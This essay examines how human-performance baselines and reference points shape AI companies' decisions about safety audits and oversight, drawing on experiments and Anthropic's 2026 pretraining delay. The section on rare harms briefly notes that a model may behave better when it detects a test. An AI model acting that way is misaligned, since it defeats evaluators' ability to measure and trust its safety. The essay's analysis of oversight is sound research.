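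In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured human oversight in hiring. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five applicants for a job, usually with advice from a simulated AI system. Two of the four qualified applicants were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Participants had four minutes for each job. The researchers analysed 1,526 decisions.

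Participants had to choose three people, so those who did not choose the unqualified applicant always took two from one racial group and one from the other. The table shows how often they favoured the white applicants for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or sales engineer.

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
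| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, participants showed no racial preference. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the AI's bias almost exactly. When the bias was severe, they corrected only about a fifth of it. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white applicants than when they had no advice.

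The task was harder than it looks, however. The four qualified applicants were closely matched, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. Each participant also saw each level of bias only once, and nobody can tell from two recommendations whether a system is biased or has picked the two best applicants. The participants were not necessarily recruiters, although those with hiring experience were apparently no better at resisting the bias.

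A reviewer who looks at one job at a time can't see a pattern that is obvious in 1,000 recommendations, so someone should check the totals across jobs. Reviewers could also make their own choice before they see the AI's, since people chose fairly without advice. Wilson and colleagues tried another remedy, in which some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. The test seemed to increase the selection of applicants who did not fit the stereotype by about 13%, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

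Poor results from human reviewers can support opposite conclusions. Suppose the company in the invented example expects the audit to cut harmful actions from ten to five per 1,000, but finds that the auditors mostly agree with the AI and prevent only one. A manager who wants to save money can argue that cancelling the audit would make almost no difference. A safety engineer can argue that the safety case relied on a safeguard that doesn't work, and that the company must repair or replace it.

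Both are right about the audit. But the company's limit is eight harmful actions per 1,000, and it now has nine. Cancelling the audit would raise the number to ten, though the company could spend the money on a second AI reviewer or a better audit instead. If the AI reviewer alone had let through only three, cancelling the audit might have been sensible.

The measurement also changes the reference point. A board that expected five failures will see nine as a loss and may want to act. If it sees only that the audit reduced failures from ten to nine, it may count this as a small success. Companies should therefore record how well they expect a safeguard to work before they test it. They could also keep testing it by slipping known bad cases into reviewers' normal work, as Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands.

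### Falling behind

A company may compare its AI with people, but it may also compare itself with its competitors or its own targets. According to prospect theory, people often take risks to escape a loss but avoid risks to protect a gain.

Imagine an AI company that is ten weeks behind its main competitor. It can skip some safety tests, which gives it an even chance of catching up or of having to redo the work and ending up 20 weeks behind. On average, skipping the tests gains no time. But the certain ten-week gap scores −17.1 on Tversky and Kahneman's value function, and the gamble scores −15.7, so the company gambles. A company that is ten weeks *ahead*, with an even chance of doubling its lead or losing it, scores 7.6 for keeping the lead and 7.0 for the gamble, so it plays safe. (Decision weights would strengthen both preferences.)

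Real companies show similar tendencies. Fiegenbaum and Thomas (1988) found that companies with lower profits tended to take more risk among American companies earning less than was typical for their industry, but less risk among those earning more. However, they measured risk by how much profits varied, which reflects bad luck as well as bold decisions. Greve (1998) studied something managers choose, changes in the format of American radio stations. Stations became less likely to change format as their performance improved, especially once it exceeded the level they aspired to.

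The most relevant evidence on safety comes from *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), in which Caskey and Ozel compared American companies' injury records with their profits. Workers suffered more injuries at companies that only just met stock analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Some managers who were about to miss a forecast seem to have increased workloads or cut safety spending. Anthropic became a public company in November 2026 and now faces such forecasts.

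Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), by contrast, argued that organisations under threat often become rigid and fall back on what they know. A company that fears for its survival may therefore avoid bold gambles. Whether this makes it safer depends on its usual practices.

### Testing the prediction on Anthropic's delay

We can test the prediction on a real case, Anthropic's decision to delay its next model. The company postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to make the model harder to steal and better aligned. It could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

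The prediction depends on what Anthropic was comparing itself with. *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI, its main competitor, in sales in the second quarter. In late November, Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) gave the two companies' models the same score. If Anthropic was comparing itself with OpenAI, it had a lead in sales to protect, and the theory predicts caution.

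But Anthropic was behind its own earlier pace. Its revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter, and its executives had to reassure investors, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. Its shares went on sale at $83 in a record $81 billion offering, and Parekh notes that they dipped below that price in the week before the announcement. Measured from past growth or the offer price, Anthropic was facing a loss, and the theory predicts more risk. (The share price may not have affected the decision, because the delay began in November and Anthropic could have made up its mind before the shares fell.)

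Anthropic was also behind a safety goal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had. A company has a reason to hurry when it is behind a sales target, but a reason to slow down when it is behind a safety standard. Whether companies behind a goal take more risk, as predicted, therefore depends on which goal they are thinking about.

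Anthropic may also have had reasons for the delay that were unrelated to reference points. Amodei argues that a leading company has more influence in moving others towards safer practices, so Anthropic may have wanted to set an example. It was also under pressure from safety advocates. Nolan reports that several prominent researchers had broken with the company, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7% when Anthropic announced the delay, so at least some investors did not see it as a costly mistake.

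It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining for six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, in which case it gave up less than it seems.

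The delay is therefore compatible with the theory if Anthropic compared itself with OpenAI or its own safety standard, but counts against the theory if Anthropic was thinking about its growth. Nobody outside the company knows which comparison mattered most, and choosing one afterwards because it fits the decision would make the prediction impossible to refute.

Competition can also cause risk-taking that prospect theory isn't needed to explain. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies warned that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A company that could lose its customers by falling behind has a good reason to hurry even if its managers weigh losses and gains equally.

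Researchers could separate these explanations by following many releases by several companies. Before each release, they would record how far the company was behind or ahead of its competitors and its own published targets. Afterwards, they would record how long it spent on safety tests and which safeguards it dropped. Ordinary competition should affect a company that is narrowly ahead almost as much as one that is narrowly behind. If reference points also matter, safety work should fall noticeably when a company slips from just ahead to just behind. The prediction would be wrong if companies spent as much time on safety when behind as when ahead.

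## How AI companies differ from the people in the experiments

The evidence behind these predictions comes mostly from students, online survey panels and managers answering questions about imaginary companies. People who decide whether to release an AI model know far more about the subject, usually decide in groups, and work for a company that profits from the release. Some of these differences should weaken the effects found in experiments, while others could strengthen or reverse them.

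### Do professionals avoid the mistakes of amateurs?

John List found in 2003 that experience can remove one form of the endowment effect. The most experienced dealers in a real market were not reluctant to swap an object they had been given. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, suggest that inexperienced people are held back mainly by uncertainty about trading, and less by uncertainty about what they want. If so, experience helps most when people repeatedly make the same kind of exchange. Unlike these dealers, an AI company seldom swaps one system of oversight for another, and it may not find out for years whether it chose badly. Experience should therefore do little to weaken a company's attachment to its existing oversight.

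Haigh and List (2005) expected experience to help professional traders too, but found the opposite. *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* compared 54 people who worked on the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade with 64 students. In each of nine rounds, participants could bet up to 100 units of money. They had a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times their bet, and otherwise lost it. Some saw the result after every round, while others placed the same bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

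If a loss weighs δ times as much as an equal gain, a single bet of one unit is attractive when

(1/3 × 2.5) − (2/3 × δ) > 0, or δ < 1.25.

Over three rounds, wins can cancel out losses, so the bets are attractive up to a δ of 1.56. Someone with a δ of 1.31, Walasek and colleagues' estimate, would turn down a single bet but accept three together.

Traders bet 45 units on average when they saw every result and 75 when they saw results in threes. Students bet 51 and 63. The traders' bets therefore rose by more than twice as much as the students', although Haigh and List paid the traders four times as much per unit to make the stakes worth their attention.

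This experiment varied how often people saw results, and a company can vary that too. A manager who gets an alert whenever the AI reviewer lets a harmful action through experiences a long series of losses, while one who reads a single annual report comparing the total with the employees' record may see one large gain. The traders' results suggest that the reporting schedule would affect even expert managers.

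Officials and politicians are closer to AI executives in one respect, because they make decisions that mostly affect other people. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, gave a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem to staff of the World Bank and the UK's aid department. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave one to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to ordinary citizens. The table shows how many chose the risky programme.

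| Participants | Described as lives saved | Described as deaths | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's students | 28% | 78% | 50 |
| World Bank and UK aid staff | 22% | 65% | 43 |
| Politicians | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| Citizens of the same countries | 36% | 71% | 35 |

The wording varied between studies, so the fairest comparison is between the politicians and the citizens, who responded about equally to the change of description. Politicians also showed a clear status quo bias. When offered two economic plans, 67% chose whichever was presented as the existing policy, compared with 64% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians favor the status quo more than citizens do, but the three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

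Other experiments have had similar results. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, combined experiments that had tested both political elites and the public, and found that the two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) points out that if an experiment had no effect on anyone, elites and the public will look alike even if they think quite differently. This concern does not apply to the disease problem, which strongly affected every group in the table.

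### What experts already know

Expertise should matter more when a comparison works by giving people new information. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, many participants probably did not know how unequal human hiring was. An AI company's safety staff may already know that people approve dangerous commands without reading them, so they would learn less from a human baseline.

An experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom supports this. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, randomly assigned each manager to watch a two-minute video about AI's productivity benefits, its potential to replace workers, or basic facts about AI companies. The productivity video had no significant average effect on plans to adopt AI, probably because most managers were already optimistic. But it made managers who had little familiarity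 with AI more willing to advocate it.

The video about replacing workers had a much larger effect, lowering managers' intention to adopt or advocate AI by 0.4 to 0.5 SD and their hiring plans by 0.2 SD. This could be a problem for the human baseline, because telling managers that AI outperforms their staff may remind them that it could replace those staff. For a manager who would have to dismiss the reviewers, the reminder might cancel out or even reverse the good impression. Executives who sell the AI to other companies have less reason to mind the reminder.

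Merritt and colleagues measured the intentions of people recruited online, and none of the videos gave failure rates for both people and AI on the same task, so the results are only indirect evidence about human baselines.

### The company picks its own baseline

Experimenters assign comparisons at random, whereas a company chooses its baseline, often pays for the measurement, and gains if the result is favourable. It can present the human baseline when people do badly and an absolute limit when people do well.

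An AI company can also mislead with accurate numbers. Suppose it tests four teams of human reviewers on 500 risky actions each, and every team would let through 40 harmful actions per 1,000 in the long run. The results will differ by chance, and the worst of the four will, on average, let through about 49 per 1,000. If the company publishes only that team's result, the human baseline will look over a fifth worse than it is.

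A suspicious board could protect itself by treating a missing human baseline as a bad sign. If the company could easily have measured human performance and would have published a flattering result, its silence suggests the result was unflattering. The participants in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment had no such reason for suspicion, so a human baseline should persuade outsiders less in practice than it did in the experiment.

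People inside an AI company may not be suspicious enough of their own model. Banuri and colleagues gave officials a small table of results and asked which conclusion it supported. When the table was about a skin cream, 65% answered correctly, but when the same numbers were about the minimum wage, only 45% did, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had chosen numbers that mislead people who read only part of the table. Officials with strong views about inequality were six or seven percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to read the table correctly when it contradicted those views. Staff who have spent a year building a model may be just as reluctant to see that it performs worse than people.

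Formal reviews do not necessarily correct this. Banuri and colleagues observe that officials are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and hiding doubtful assumptions in footnotes and appendices. An AI company could do the same with a safety case, for instance by mentioning only in an appendix that its human reviewers had ten seconds per decision.

One remedy is to choose the comparison before anyone has seen the results. In established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before they identify and analyse the risks. A company could likewise commit in advance to a group of reviewers, a set of tasks and a sample size, and have an outside organisation do the measuring.

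### Committees and procedures

In most experiments, one person gives one answer, but a release decision usually involves several people. Banuri and colleagues tested whether discussion helps by having 81 economists from the UK aid department answer alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Pairs read the table of results about 12% more accurately, although some of the gain may have come from having a second try. According to a summary by the World Bank, discussion also removed the *sunk cost* bias, the tendency to continue with a project because of what it has already cost.

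But discussion did not reduce the effect of describing outcomes as gains or losses. There were only 39 pairs, too few to detect a moderate reduction. Still, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about foreign policy. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer says that group discussion is unlikely to make people less willing to take risks after a setback.

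Banuri and colleagues suspect that discussion works when people can recognise the right answer once somebody points it out. If so, a committee would probably notice a manager comparing the AI reviewer's ten failures with zero instead of with the employees' 40. It would be less likely to notice that starting the presentation with the 40 had made everyone value the audit less.

Public scrutiny may not help much either. Sheffer and colleagues asked politicians whether to put another $100 million into a government loan programme that had lost money. Of those who read that an election was a month away and reporters were asking about their vote, 81% said yes, compared with 86% of the others. That difference could be due to chance. Overall, 84% of politicians and 71% of citizens voted to continue the programme.

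Sheffer and colleagues take this to mean that politicians are more prone to the sunk cost bias. However, officials in the question expected the extra money to recover all the losses, so politicians may have voted yes simply because they trusted the forecast. Politicians were also no keener to continue when the programme had lost $200 million than when it had lost $50 million. It is therefore unclear whether spending a fortune on training a model would make an executive more inclined to release it.

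Organisations also have habits that no individual participant has. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) followed up 73 experiments in which US city departments had tested new letters, emails and similar messages. The cities later adopted the new version in only 27% of cases. Strong evidence made little difference, since cities adopted 30% of the versions that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had not. But they adopted 67% of the changes to messages they already sent, and only 12% of new messages.

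Cities did not randomly choose which projects would change an existing message, so those projects may have differed in other ways. But DellaVigna and colleagues think organisational inertia is a leading explanation, because a change to an existing message becomes part of the routine. If AI companies behave similarly, the preference for existing oversight will be stronger in practice than in experiments with individuals. A new check is also more likely to last if the company adds it to a review staff already do.

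### Rare harms and doubtful tests

Cowgill and colleagues could give participants exact figures, but an AI company has none for catastrophes. If a system passes n tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. The company would need about 30 million tests without a failure to show, by testing alone, that the rate is below one in ten million.

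Even that assumes the tests resemble real use. A model may behave better when it detects a test, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal the difference.

This uncertainty could reverse the effect of the human baseline. As in the earlier calculation for an uncertain AI reviewer, a cautious board that uses the existing process as its reference point may refuse an AI whose test results it does not trust. However, a board that wants to approve the AI will more easily believe a favourable interpretation when the evidence is unclear.

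### Competition and liability

The participants also gave up nothing by asking for a safer system. An AI company that delays a release may lose customers, and one that releases a harmful product may be sued.

The choice of comparison can become unimportant when an audit would seriously set a company back. Suppose the value managers place on an audit follows a bell curve, and a human baseline lowers that value for each of them by 0.26 SD, the difference between the two groups in Cowgill and colleagues' first study. If half of the managers would otherwise buy the audit, the baseline reduces the share to 40%. If the audit would delay a release by months, so that only 5% would otherwise buy it, the baseline reduces the share to about 3%. Under strong competition, reference points may therefore explain little, because most companies would neglect the audit anyway.

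Legal liability can have the opposite effect. A company might defend itself in court by showing that its AI was safer than the people it replaced. But the documents it uses to show this could also reveal that it knew an affordable audit would have prevented the harm and decided against it. A company that fears this may keep the audit even if its managers see little value in it, or it may avoid measuring what an audit would achieve so that it doesn't create evidence against itself.

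### How much effects shrink outside research

Effects in published experiments are often much larger than those that organisations find when they try the same idea themselves. The best evidence comes from *nudges*, small changes to how a choice is presented that don't change the options or incentives. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two US teams that test nudges for government. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points. Among trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

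DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to *selective publication*, in which researchers and journals favour significant results. They report in an earlier version of the paper that the typical published nudge had 484 people in its group, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. A small study can usually find a significant result only if the effect is large or luck exaggerates it. If the studies without such luck stay unpublished, the published average is too high. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the nudges. Academics, for example, used personal contact more often than governments, which relied on letters and emails.

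Removing 70% of the gap between the academic and government averages would lower the academic average from 8.7 to about 3.6 points, and the government average is about 40% of that. As a rough estimate for the human baseline, if the 0.26 SD difference also shrank to 40% of its size inside a company, it would be about 0.10 SD.

Comparing safety baselines is very different from sending reminders about fines, so the true reduction could be larger or smaller. These results are also no reason to expect defaults to have small effects in an AI company's own products, where the company controls them. The government teams could rarely change defaults, and DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that did.

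### A better test

The most useful experiment would involve people who review AI releases. Each reviewer would read a safety case with the same test results for the AI. Researchers would randomly decide whether to include the human baseline and, separately, whether to include an absolute risk limit, which makes four versions. Some cases should describe an AI that does worse than people, since Cowgill and colleagues tested only favourable comparisons.

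Reviewers would then say whether the company should release the system. Separately, they would say which safeguards they would require if it were released, and how much cost and delay they would accept for them. Everyone should answer the question about safeguards, including those who voted against release. If only those who approved release answered it, a version that persuaded more doubtful reviewers to approve the system might seem to increase support for safeguards just because those reviewers are more cautious.

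Hiding relevant facts from people making a real decision would be irresponsible. Reviewers could instead record a first judgement using their own version, then see all the information before making the final decision. The researchers would analyse the first judgements.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If d is the difference between two equal groups in SDs, each group needs about

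n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> / d<sup>2</sup>

people. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% *power*, meaning that it would detect a real effect of that size four times out of five.

| Size of the effect (SD) | Where the figure comes from | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Effect of the human figures on recommendations, Study 1 | about 37 |
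| 0.26 | Difference in the effect of the promised fairness work, Study 1 | about 232 |
| 0.16 | The same difference, Study 2 | about 613 |
| 0.10 | The Study 1 difference after the rough reduction above | about 1,570 |

If the effect is 0.26 SD, 464 reviewers would be enough to test both the human baseline and the risk limit, because each comparison uses all the reviewers. Testing whether the risk limit cancels the effect of the human baseline would take about four times as many. Probably no AI company has even 232 people who make such decisions.

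Researchers could get round this by asking each reviewer to judge many cases. Suppose each reviewer judges 20 cases, ten with the human baseline and ten without, and the correlation between a reviewer's answers to different cases is 0.5. About 14 reviewers would then be enough to detect an effect of 0.26 SD if the baseline affected them all equally. If the effect varied between reviewers with an SD of 0.3, the experiment would need about 24. The cases would have to concern different tasks, so that a human failure rate from one did not influence the next. Even so, reviewers might guess the purpose of the experiment and try to be consistent.

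Several companies could also take part in the same experiment, with an independent organisation assigning the versions within each company. Participants could include safety engineers, outside evaluators, company directors and regulators, who all influence these decisions. This group would be large enough to give a reliable average, but it would include too few people with the final say over a release to show whether they respond differently from the others.

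Companies could run a larger test on routine decisions, such as whether to let an agent use a new tool, because these happen far more often than major releases. Researchers could check months later which safeguards were still in place. The results would apply less directly to catastrophic risks, but they would show what companies do as well as what their staff say they would do.

Whatever form the experiment takes, the companies should agree, before they know the results, to publish them, because a company might be slower to announce that human baselines weaken its safeguards than that they don't.
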